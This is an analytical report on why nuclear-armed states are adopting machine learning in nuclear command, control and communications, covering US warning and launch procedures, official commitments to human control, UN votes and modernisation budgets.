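# Why nuclear-armed states adopt machine learning in nuclear command and control, and what this does to safety

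## How nuclear command and control works and where machine learning could enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, networks, command posts, people and procedures that a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and direct its nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons (the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea), and each needs some version of NC3. Computers entered the American version in the 1950s, when an air-defence network called SAGE began to process radar data using rules that engineers had written. With machine learning, engineers fit the software's behaviour to data instead of writing the rules themselves. Armed forces now have several reasons to want such software in the systems that warn of attack, brief leaders and carry orders. An error in any of these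 systems could help to start a nuclear war or leave a state unable to respond to an attack.

Most of what outsiders know concerns the United States. Its NC3 comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Many of them also serve conventional forces, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes China's system as simpler, with no Cold War hardware to retrofit. It also reports that India and Pakistan place control under collective bodies and keep their command hubs near their political centres. Any nuclear state therefore faces roughly the same tasks as those in the American sequence, but who performs them can differ from country to country.

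### Five functions and a double requirement

The Pentagon's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, lists five essential functions of nuclear command and control. The first is detection, warning and attack characterisation, which means establishing whether missiles are in flight, what kind they are and where they will land. The second is adaptive nuclear planning, which means preparing strike options and changing them as a crisis develops. The third is conferencing, which connects the president, advisers and commanders on a secure line. The fourth is receiving and executing the president's orders. The fifth is managing and directing the forces, from training and maintenance in peacetime to keeping track of them in war. Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists only four, but they include lasting control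 over any forces that survive an attack.

Nuclear command and control must satisfy a requirement that practitioners call "always/never". Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without that order. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls these two halves positive and negative control. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe a difficult balance between opposed outcomes. For example, an extra radio path to a submarine makes a genuine order more likely to arrive, but also gives a forger another way in. Similarly, a warning system that operators tune to miss nothing will produce more false alarms. Anyone who claims that machine learning makes NC3 safer therefore needs to specify whether they mean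 positive or negative control.

### From a satellite's first signal to an order

When a missile launches from a silo on the far side of the Arctic, American infrared satellites pick up its hot exhaust within minutes. At first it is only a bright spot, which might not be a missile. A 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, divides the work at this stage into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking an event out from a background of aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means working out from its position and heading whether it threatens anyone, and notification means passing the result to command centres. The Nautilus Institute obtained the instruction under freedom of information law, and its director explains the text in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. (Hayes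 is not the Hays of *On the Precipice*.)

Operators can adjust the balance between catching real events and reporting false ones, but according to the instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". The United States uses two settings. Against short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders accept more false reports to get faster warning, because troops under fire have very little time to take cover. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires unambiguous warning. The released copy of the instruction has many redactions, and later orders may have replaced it, though Hayes thinks the basic design still holds.

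Next, ground-based radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain look for the missile in the middle of its flight. Under the principle of dual phenomenology, two independent sources that rely on different physics should report the same event before anyone believes it. A fault or trick that fools an infrared detector is unlikely to produce a matching radar echo. Hays calls dual phenomenology a requirement. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of an official handbook, states only that the two sources "help clarify the operational situation". Hays also suggests that the satellites' report alone might be enough to wake the president. Public documents do not make clear how far a decision could go on one sensor.

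Officers then have to judge what the sensors have reported. According to the handbook, staff confirm what automated displays show by calling the sensor sites, and an assessment then combines the sensor data with the judgement of the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command. Meanwhile, officers confer in a series of calls. During the Cold War, according to *Defensive Watch* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon's command centre routinely opened a Missile Display Conference for each foreign launch, and NORAD's director quickly told the others whether the launch threatened North America. A more worrying report led to a Threat Assessment Conference, as in October 1979, when a radar in Oregon registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The names have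 since changed (the 2011 instruction has National Event and National Threat conferences), but the structure of escalating calls remains. In Hays's account, officers use the early calls to assess the warning, later ones to coordinate a response as the evidence becomes firmer, and the last to oversee the sending of orders.

The assessment goes over an emergency line to the president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only the president can authorise nuclear use. A military aide carries the war plans in a briefcase. The president confirms their identity with codes from a card, then chooses a prepared option or one that planners have adapted to the crisis. All of this may have to happen within half an hour of the first warning, or much less.

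If the president orders a strike, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order. They send it by several routes at once, including satellites, ordinary radio and very-low-frequency signals, which can reach submerged submarines and are transmitted by aircraft trailing long antennas. Crews decode the message and check it against sealed codes, and two people must act together. Most American weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with the right code. Hays notes that the locks' designers meant them to slow the process down.

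Strategic Command measures this last stretch. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction that requires each service to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything needed to commit a weapon in time. The instruction also grades the radio links between airborne command posts and missile fields, with 99 per cent connectivity counted as satisfactory and anything under 96 per cent as unacceptable. The results are secret. However, the instruction mostly measures the "always" half of always/never. Hayes points out that its formula for the chance that a weapon reaches its target assumes that somebody issued the order properly.

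### When a state means to retaliate

How much a state relies on its warning sensors depends on its plan for retaliation. Under launch on warning, it fires on sensor evidence, before any incoming warhead has exploded. Under what Hays calls launch under attack, it waits for the first nuclear explosions on its own or allied territory, though some writers use that term for a launch on sensor evidence alone. A state that rides out an attack retaliates with what is left after the strike ends, so it needs a second-strike capability, meaning forces and communications that can survive. The United States declines to say which posture it would follow, and Hays writes that U.S. plans contain elements of all three.

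Launch on warning has long been part of those plans. The National Security Archive (2019) traces it to the Cold War practice of marking enemy missile bases, air bases and command centres as "time urgent" targets, to be struck as soon as warning arrived. A state that intends to fire on warning depends heavily on its sensors and the software behind them, because a false alarm could start the war. A false alarm matters much less to a state that intends to ride out an attack, which instead needs software that can identify which of its forces have survived and keep it in contact with them.

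### Rules, classifiers and language models

Writers on nuclear command and control tend to call all the relevant software "AI", which causes confusion. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) states that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. That is true of rules-based automation, but it is not evidence that machine learning has a long record there. The primer itself does not keep the two separate. It lists expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, as software that always gives the same output for the same input, but then describes them as improving with experience.

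Rules-based automation follows instructions that its designers wrote. For example, a rule might raise an alert if an infrared source brightens and climbs along a path that fits a known missile. When such a program makes a mistake, an engineer can usually find the line of code that caused it. Mishra and Reiner report that missile warning relies on tools of this kind, which identify a launch and its trajectory and pass the result to people for validation. They also report that security planners have historically preferred software whose logic they could verify.

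To build a machine-learning classifier, engineers start with examples, such as thousands of sensor recordings labeled "missile" or "not a missile". Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The classifier then gives each new recording a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which an alarm sounds. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer missiles but raises more false alarms. The 2011 instruction describes the same trade-off, and machine learning does not remove it. A classifier is an improvement only if its scores separate missiles from everything else better than the old rules did.

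Large language models are also a product of machine learning, but their output is harder to check than a classifier's. They learn to predict text from enormous collections of it, and can then summarise reports, translate, answer questions or draft a plan. An engineer can count a classifier's errors against the labels, but a summary of forty intelligence reports has no single correct version, and the same request may produce a different summary each time. A reader with five minutes may never notice what the summary left out.

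The table below roughly sorts by function the uses that Hays, Saltini and colleagues, and Mishra and Reiner discuss. The entries for language models are partly inference, and only the rules-based column describes long-standing practice.

| Function | Rules-based automation | Classifiers and other predictive models | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Matching signals to known launches and trajectories | Rejecting debris and solar reflections; telling warheads from decoys | Summarising intelligence that bears on a warning |
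| Planning | Computing expected damage from fixed formulas | Updating and ranking targets as new data arrive | Drafting and comparing options; simulating an adversary's reaction |
| Conferencing | Automated displays | Choosing which reports leaders see first | Briefings, translation, answers to leaders' questions |
| Orders | Message formats and authentication | Spotting jamming or intrusion; rerouting messages | Little obvious role |
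| Force management | Routine status reports | Predicting equipment failure; assessing damage after a strike | Technical manuals, staff paperwork, training exercises |

It is hard to establish how much of this already exists. NORAD has a tool called Pathfinder, which Mishra and Reiner say combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Saltini and colleagues conclude that AI is very probably being integrated into NC3. They cite OpenAI's work with the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, and a classified collaboration between Anthropic and the agency that oversees those laboratories. That inference seems too quick, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning network or transmit launch orders. Their use of language models shows interest in the technology for nuclear work generally. Hays writes that the United States has made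 no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

Data fusion can weaken dual phenomenology, which protects against error because the satellite and the radar fail independently. If one learned model combines both feeds into a single assessment, a flaw in that model can corrupt the reading of both sensors at once. Designers could avoid this by keeping the separate reports in front of the officers, but fusion is attractive because nobody has to look at them separately.

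### Distance from the launch decision

Hays sorts possible uses by risk. The high-risk group contains strikes that software executes without human authorisation, threat assessments by opaque models that drive a launch on warning, and crisis advice that leaders treat as authoritative because they have no time to question it. The low-risk group contains predictive maintenance of antennas and radio stations, equipment monitoring and training simulators. The ranking is one expert's judgement, and Hays labels it illustrative. The main distinction is still sound, because errors in the low-risk group do little harm. For example, a wrong prediction that a cooling pump will fail wastes a few hours of a technician's time.

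Network defence falls in between. Saltini and colleagues argue that communications are a natural place for AI because people cannot move messages around a damaged or jammed network fast enough. But Hays observes that software that reroutes traffic might bypass a key decision-maker, shifting authority to somebody else without anyone choosing to. Some low-risk uses can also affect the decision more directly than they appear to. Hays puts diagnostics for early-warning sensors in the low-risk group, yet an officer who believes a faulty radar is working properly will give its report too much weight in a crisis.

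### The pressures to adopt, and the limits of public evidence

Five pressures push armed forces towards machine learning. Leaders would have only minutes to decide how to respond to a missile attack, and software that speeds up sensing and briefing might give them more time. Sensors produce more data than analysts can read. Much of the equipment dates from the Cold War and needs replacing, so armed forces can add machine learning when they replace it. Each government fears that a rival's command system will become faster or more capable than its own. People also make mistakes, particularly when they are tired or spend most of their time watching for something that never happens.

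Outsiders can judge the strength of these pressures only in part, because most of the details are classified. Hays notes that the rules for certifying NC3 systems are secret, as are the reliability figures that Strategic Command collects. Official statements show what a government wants others to believe about its intentions. Budgets list programmes and sums but rarely describe algorithms. Calculations rely on assumptions about how well the real sensors perform, and experiments put volunteers or commercial models into invented crises. Even people with security clearances can find the systems hard to explain. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that the command had never lost its connection with the nuclear force in 27 months. In testimony quoted by Hayes, he attributed this to a system built fifty years earlier along unusual pathways, and said, "I really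 can't effectively explain that to you."

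## Official statements: what nuclear-armed states say they want and what they have promised

General Hyten could not explain to Congress why the old command and control system worked so well. Two later heads of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) want to add AI to it: General Anthony Cotton, who took charge in December 2022, and Admiral Richard Correll, the current commander. Both promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Six other nuclear-armed governments have made some version of that promise, usually without explaining what they want the technology for.

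### What American commanders want from AI

Cotton gave his reasons at a conference on defence intelligence systems in October 2024. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, they were growing threats, an overwhelming flow of sensor data and increasing worries about cybersecurity. He thought AI could automate data collection, speed up sharing with allies and give leaders more "decision space". Officers generally use this phrase for the time and choices a leader has left before events force a decision. In a missile attack, software could add to that time only by shortening the steps between the first infrared signal and the president's briefing.

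Four of the five pressures to adopt machine learning appear in that speech: speed, data, the need to modernise old equipment, and the wish to stay ahead of adversaries. The fifth, reducing human error, does not appear in the magazine's account. This is a little surprising, because it is the only one of the five that is more about safety than military advantage.

Cotton did acknowledge dangers, telling the conference, "We must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us," and asking for research into cascading effects, unexpected behaviour and the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decisions. A cascade happens when one model's mistake becomes another model's input. Integration is indirect when, for example, an intelligence agency uses a language model to summarise reports and the summary later influences a nuclear decision, even though the model was never installed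 in NC3. But in the same speech, Cotton said that superior AI would allow closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities, which Cotton counted as a gain for deterrence. These positions are in tension, because every new link between conventional and nuclear systems is another route by which software can indirectly influence a nuclear decision.

By February 2026 STRATCOM's language had become bolder. In its *Mission Statement*, the command lists AI, machine learning and quantum sensors among the technologies it wants to apply across its work, and accepts that this means "taking informed risk". It also wants to offer the president options that combine nuclear, conventional and "non-kinetic" means such as cyberattack. Its one fixed limit is that it will not give up human-in-the-loop decisions on using nuclear weapons.

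Correll went further in a posture statement in March 2026, writing that "AI and ML are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, quotes the statement in the Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The quoted sentence names only one use, the analysis of large streams of data, and does not show whether machine learning already helps to decide if a radar echo is a warhead. STRATCOM's mission is also wide. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, his written answers to the Senate before taking the post, Correll listed six assigned responsibilities, including NC3, global strike and operations in the electromagnetic spectrum. Analysts could rely on machine learning every day in several of these areas without using it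 for missile warning.

STRATCOM has a Command Data and AI Center, which is some evidence that an organisation backs its statements. Its chief data scientist, Martin Apprich, spoke at a university conference on AI in 2026. According to the speaker profile (South Dakota State University, *Martin R. Apprich*), Apprich previously led work on mathematical models that predict levels of military and strategic risk. The profile is good evidence that the command employs people to build such models, but it gives very little information about where the models are used.

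Correll returned to the subject in August 2026, this time describing AI mostly as a threat. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Correll named information warfare, precision strike, and machine learning and AI as the three trends changing strategy, and warned that states were experimenting with deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns to constrain their opponents' "political decision space". Cotton had wanted AI to widen that space for American leaders. If rivals use the same technology to narrow it, the case for adoption becomes partly defensive, since analysts may need software to recognise a forged video of a mobilisation before a president reacts to it. Breaking Defense's *'No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,' STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports another part of the argument, that control of information may come to matter as much as control of territory.

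Both commanders rule out a machine that decides on nuclear use, but not software that assesses a warning, ranks targets, drafts strike options or predicts how an enemy will respond. Kimball objects to this gap, arguing that faster processing allows a faster tempo of operations, which may undermine human oversight of the plans as well as of the final decision. The argument is plausible, but it depends on what commanders do with the time they save. If software prepares an assessment two minutes sooner, oversight improves if officers use those minutes to question it, but not if they bring the president's deadline forward by the same amount.

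### How urgent is it?

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) suggest that the American effort is much less urgent. Asked in June 2026 whether nuclear AI was a Pentagon priority, they said it was one concern among many and was "clearly taking a back seat". The department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They added that nuclear work had not stopped, citing NC3 cybersecurity as an example.

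This can be reconciled with Correll's "integral", because Scharre and Depp are ranking priorities across the whole Department of Defense, while Correll was describing one command within it. The use Correll names, interpreting large amounts of data, is also close to the intelligence analysis that Scharre and Depp rank first. The two accounts do differ on how much effort goes into nuclear systems specifically. There is a case for preferring Scharre and Depp on this point, since they have no command to fund and had already written about the subject at length in 2024. But they are outsiders, and might not know about a classified programme to put machine learning into missile warning.

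Officials also have several reasons to overstate what they are doing, most obviously to win funding. Each year a commander explains to Congress, in a posture statement, what the command does and needs. NC3 competes for funds with a new bomber, a new land-based missile and a new submarine, and Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that it gets little attention beside them. Calling a technology integral rather than promising gives a commander a stronger claim on next year's budget.

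The chain of command is another reason to treat Correll's sentence as weak evidence of how deeply AI has changed the work. The sentence begins by referring to the department's initiative to create an "AI-first" workforce. The Pentagon's leadership had told its commands to adopt AI, and Correll was reporting that STRATCOM had done so. Subordinates in any large organisation write sentences like this.

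Deterrence also gives commanders a motive to sound confident about a new technology, whether or not it works yet. Cotton said that adversaries "must know" that American nuclear command is ready at every hour and that nobody can defeat it. Because this message is meant for adversaries, it is evidence of what Cotton wants them to believe, though it may also be true. Rivals who believe such claims may hurry to match the technology.

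Practical obstacles favour a slow pace in any case. Chris Adams, who manages strategic space systems at the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, said that engineers update NC3 piece by piece over many years. Adams compared the work to crossing a playground by hanging rings, where a child grabs the next ring before letting go of the last. Northrop Grumman would profit from faster replacement, which makes Adams's advice to go carefully somewhat more credible.

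Cotton's speech and Scharre and Depp's assessment agree on one nuclear use of machine learning, cybersecurity, which is relatively easy to defend on safety grounds. A program that learns what normal network traffic looks like can flag intruders that existing rules would miss. This helps keep forged orders out (negative control) and genuine orders moving (positive control). But if the program mistakes an unusual genuine message for an attack and cuts off the station that sent it, it damages positive control, perhaps when that control is most needed. Designers can reduce this risk by having the program raise an alert and leaving the disconnection to a technician, though they then lose some of the speed that made the program attractive.

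### Eight governments that explain less

Nuclear-armed governments other than the United States have published promises about AI but hardly any reasons for wanting it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects official statements from the United States and six other states. None of the passages it quotes from those six identifies a machine-learning programme in a nuclear warning or launch system. Such programmes may still exist, because most of the statements come from diplomats writing for the United Nations or for treaty meetings, who have no particular reason to mention them.

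Britain comes closest to declaring an interest in using AI in its nuclear systems. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the government promised human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for such use without confirming any. France has said less on its own behalf. In October 2025 it spoke for itself, Britain and the United States when the three declined to support a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, complaining that the text gave too little weight to the technology's potential benefits. The complaint implies that they see some, but France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) does not list them.

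Russia has described limits on its use of AI but not its aims. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint and named the human decision-maker as the person responsible for any use of force, but it did not say what AI might do for Russian nuclear forces. Western writers often mention Perimeter, a system for passing on a launch order if the leadership was dead, but Soviet engineers designed it decades ago and it does not show how Russia uses machine learning today. English readers also have to rely on unofficial machine translations of the relevant Russian statements, so it would be unwise to base a conclusion on a single word.

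In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China says it wants weapons systems under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This is a reason for restraint and doesn't indicate why China might adopt machine learning. The structure of its forces may suggest some possible pressures, though this is inference and Chinese officials may see the matter quite differently. China has little Cold War hardware to replace, so obsolete equipment should be a weaker reason for adoption there than in the United States, but designers starting afresh could include machine learning from the outset.

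India's entry in the Association's collection is one sentence by its foreign secretary. Pakistan has said more, mainly about dangers. Missiles could cross between the two countries in a few minutes, so faster warning should be more valuable to them than to almost anyone else. Neither government gives this as a motive in the statements the Association quotes, and the fact that a programme would be useful to them is not evidence that they have one.

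The Association has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Israel does not officially acknowledge that it has nuclear weapons, so it is unlikely to describe publicly how it commands them. Both states voted against the UN resolution, but their votes and official statements do not show what they want from machine learning or whether they already use it in nuclear command.

All nine states have some good reasons for secrecy. An attacker who knew which features of a signal a warning classifier relied on could try to fake them, or to hide them during a real attack. A country with a small arsenal might also fear that any description of its command network would help an enemy find and destroy it. Governments lose little by staying silent, because other states cannot check for a software update in a bunker as easily as they can spot a new missile silo in satellite photographs.

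Officials probably exaggerate how essential AI is to deterrence, because such a general claim reveals nothing sensitive and may impress both legislators and enemies. They probably also withhold details such as which software reads which sensor, because those could help an attacker. As a result, the public record contains plenty of enthusiasm and almost no specifications. It would look much the same whether a state had integrated machine learning deeply into its warning system or had only bought a tool for sorting documents.

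### The promise of human control

Governments publicise their promises, which makes them easier to study than the programmes. In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the main nuclear states affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also recommended talks with Russia and China on how AI affects stability in a crisis. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the three committed themselves to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. Two months later the Biden administration repeated the commitment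 in its Nuclear Posture Review and applied it to decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it.

The word "informing" means that people must also take part in the steps that tell the president what is happening. Without it, a government could keep its promise by having a president press the button after a machine had done everything else. It is unclear how far back those steps go. Suppose that a classifier discards a faint infrared source as sunlight reflected from a cloud, and no officer ever sees it. One could argue that the classifier has taken an action critical to informing the president. One could also argue that software has always filtered sensor noise, and that the officers who assess the remaining signals are the humans in the loop. The published wording allows either reading, and a lot of useful and dangerous software would break the promise under the first but not the second.

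Congress adopted a narrower principle in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The section makes it US policy that the use of AI must not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear employment. "Positive" means that somebody must act before a weapon is launched, so a system that launched unless an officer vetoed it would violate the principle. The requirement is valuable, but it covers only what happens after the president has decided and does not mention the warning and advice that led to the decision. It also contains no technical test that an engineer could apply to a new system.

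The Trump administration restated the American commitment in its May 2026 national report for the next NPT review, promising a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use. The new text adds "in all cases" to the 2022 wording but drops the reference to all critical actions. A suspicious reader could argue that one officer passing on a machine's assessment would now meet the requirement for informing decisions, whereas the earlier text called for a person at every critical step. The drafters may equally well have intended no change.

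China joined in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time that Beijing and Washington had taken this position together. Scharre and Depp, who had earlier called for such a statement, describe it as a valuable first step with much work still to follow. The statement covers only the decision, not the steps that inform it or carry it out, so a machine learning model could write the entire briefing that precedes the decision without breaching it.

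Russia, India and Pakistan bring the total to seven. Russia told the 2026 NPT review that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in nuclear matters, under strict oversight by its highest leaders. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan noted in a submission to the United Nations that some states had committed to meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It said it supported the principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Like the United States, Britain and France, Pakistan also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which contains the language on informing and executing.

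Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a study of how language models answer questions on nuclear policy, count the same seven but add "in some form". The qualifier is justified. Pakistan has endorsed a principle rather than described its own practice. Britain's 2022 strategy promised *political* control, which a prime minister can retain even if the system's operators mostly follow recommendations on a screen. Russia has objected to putting "meaningful human control", the phrase Pakistan wants everyone to accept, into international agreements, on the grounds that international law doesn't clearly define it. Russia raised the same objection to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", which are roughly the properties an outsider would want to examine to find out whether a human was in control.

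According to the Arms Control Association, states have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and as of July 2026 the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. The Pentagon's 2012 definition concerns weapons that require an operator to select and authorise specific targets. It fits a drone better than a warning network, where there is no target to authorise and a wrong number on a display can cause the damage.

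The commitments make it less likely that software will start a launch by itself. This improves negative control, and governments give up very little by agreeing to it, since few leaders would want to hand over such a decision anyway. The commitments do much less to protect against a person believing a false warning. An officer who has two minutes, a high-confidence assessment on the screen and no independent way to check it may simply accept the assessment, and the state would still be complying with its commitments.

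### Votes at the United Nations

Non-nuclear states have tried to make these promises more demanding. In 2024 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 165 to two for a resolution on military AI in general, with Russia and North Korea against (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). The United States supported that resolution but voted against its successor a year later. The American delegation feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It also called UN attempts to determine the future of AI a gross violation of national sovereignty (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*).

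In the same weeks of autumn 2025, Mexico proposed the first resolution specifically about AI in nuclear command. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) voted against it, as did Argentina and Burundi. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

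In its 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that contain AI. This goes well beyond the Biden–Xi formula, which covers only the decision to fire. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that their systems will not autonomously start decisions on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies, as far as national security allows. Its technical concerns included malfunction, intrusion, hallucination and bias in training data, and it feared that AI might shorten the time leaders have to respond. The resolution is not legally binding.

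The opponents gave different reasons. The United States, Britain and France said that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. They had a point, because the text mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as verification and transparency, and omits better warning and safer communications. In the same explanation, they repeated their commitment to human control. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the issue before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan, which abstained, argued that the resolution left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose about them. According to the same commentary, China's reasoning resembled that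 of the other nuclear powers.

| State | Public commitment on human control | Does it mention what informs the decision? | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for informing and executing presidential decisions (2022, restated 2026) | Yes | Against |
| United Kingdom | Human political control; joint commitment on critical actions (2022) | Yes | Against |
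| France | Joint commitment on critical actions (2022, noted again in 2026) | Yes | Against |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role (2026) | No | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | No | Abstained |
| India | Nuclear decisions remain under human control (2026) | No | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions on use; endorsed the 2024 Blueprint | Yes, in the Blueprint | Abstained |
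| Israel | None listed by the Arms Control Association | – | Against |
| North Korea | None listed by the Arms Control Association | – | Against |

The three governments with the most detailed commitments all voted against the resolution, probably because they are willing to make a promise in their own words but unwilling to let other countries define it or ask how they are carrying it out. Their votes don't show that they secretly want machines to launch missiles. RSIS similarly suggests that the opponents wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

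### The treaty review of 2026

The next attempt came at the NPT review conference in New York in spring 2026. Sethi and Samudra (2026) write that proposals to keep humans in control of NC3 had unusually broad support at first. The second revision of the draft outcome document called for full human control at all times and for measures to reduce the risks of AI. The third revision dropped the language on human control. Elbahtimy writes in *One Day To Go*, a commentary on the drafts written the day before the conference ended, that only a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies replaced it.

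InDepthNews, a news site, reports that only Russia had opposed the passage on AI in earlier drafts. That fits Russia's dislike of undefined terms and its view that nuclear powers should talk among themselves first. But this is a single news report, and other delegations may have shared the objection but let Russia raise it. Russia had just told the same conference that human judgement was decisive in its own nuclear forces, so it presumably objected to putting this idea in a collective text, not to the idea itself.

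The conference then ended without an agreed outcome document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The main dispute was about Iran, not AI. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the US delegation insisted on keeping a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it. The passage on human control would therefore not have been adopted even if Russia had let it stand. Even an agreed document would not have covered every nuclear-armed state, since India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty and North Korea says it has left.

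Diplomats have continued to discuss the issue since then, mostly in forums that cannot bind the nuclear-armed states. In June 2026, governments and campaign groups met in Geneva for three days of informal discussion about military AI, the first such meeting under UN auspices (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed country to keep its weapons under human control and warned against building AI into nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (Associated Press, carried by WSB Radio as *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

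## Audits and budgets: how old the systems are and what replaces them

Congress pays for American nuclear forces and orders regular reports on what it is buying, so outsiders know more about ageing equipment than about any other pressure to adopt machine learning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Cotton considered the command network in 2024 to be decades old and in desperate need of an upgrade, which is true of only some parts of it.

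### Old aircraft, younger satellites

The aircraft are the clearest example of how old the systems are. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, would serve as a flying command post for the president if an attack destroyed the centres on the ground. The Air Force received the first aircraft of this family in the 1970s. The Navy's E-6B, a converted Boeing 707, relays orders to submarines and can also control the launch of land-based missiles. The Navy received the original version in 1989 and is now extending the aircraft's service life until 2038.

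Some ground equipment is even older. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries emergency action messages to commanders in the field, dates from 1963. It recently still ran on a 1970s IBM computer, according to *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization* (Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2020), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

The satellites are much newer. The United States launched the first of its current hardened communications satellites in 2010 and began deploying its current infrared warning satellites in 2011. The table lists the main components as the Congressional Research Service described them in January 2026. The details of the missile fields come from the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025).

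| Component | In service now | Planned replacement | Pentagon request for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning satellites | Space-Based Infrared System, since 2011 | Next-Gen OPIR, then many smaller satellites in lower orbits | $3.5 billion, plus $9.4 billion from a separate 2025 law |
| Warning radars | PAVE PAWS, PARCS and COBRA DANE | Periodic upgrades | Not listed |
| Hardened communications satellites | AEHF, since 2010 | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | $1.3 billion |
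| Flying command post | E-4B, from a 1970s design | E-4C | $1.8 billion |
| Radio relay to submarines | E-6B, from 1989 | E-130J | $1.2 billion |
| Airborne control of land-based missiles | Also the E-6B | "Looking Glass-Next", not yet settled | Not listed |
| Missile-field communications | Minuteman III launch centres and cables | New equipment in 45 launch centres, fibre-optic cable | Part of the Sentinel missile programme |

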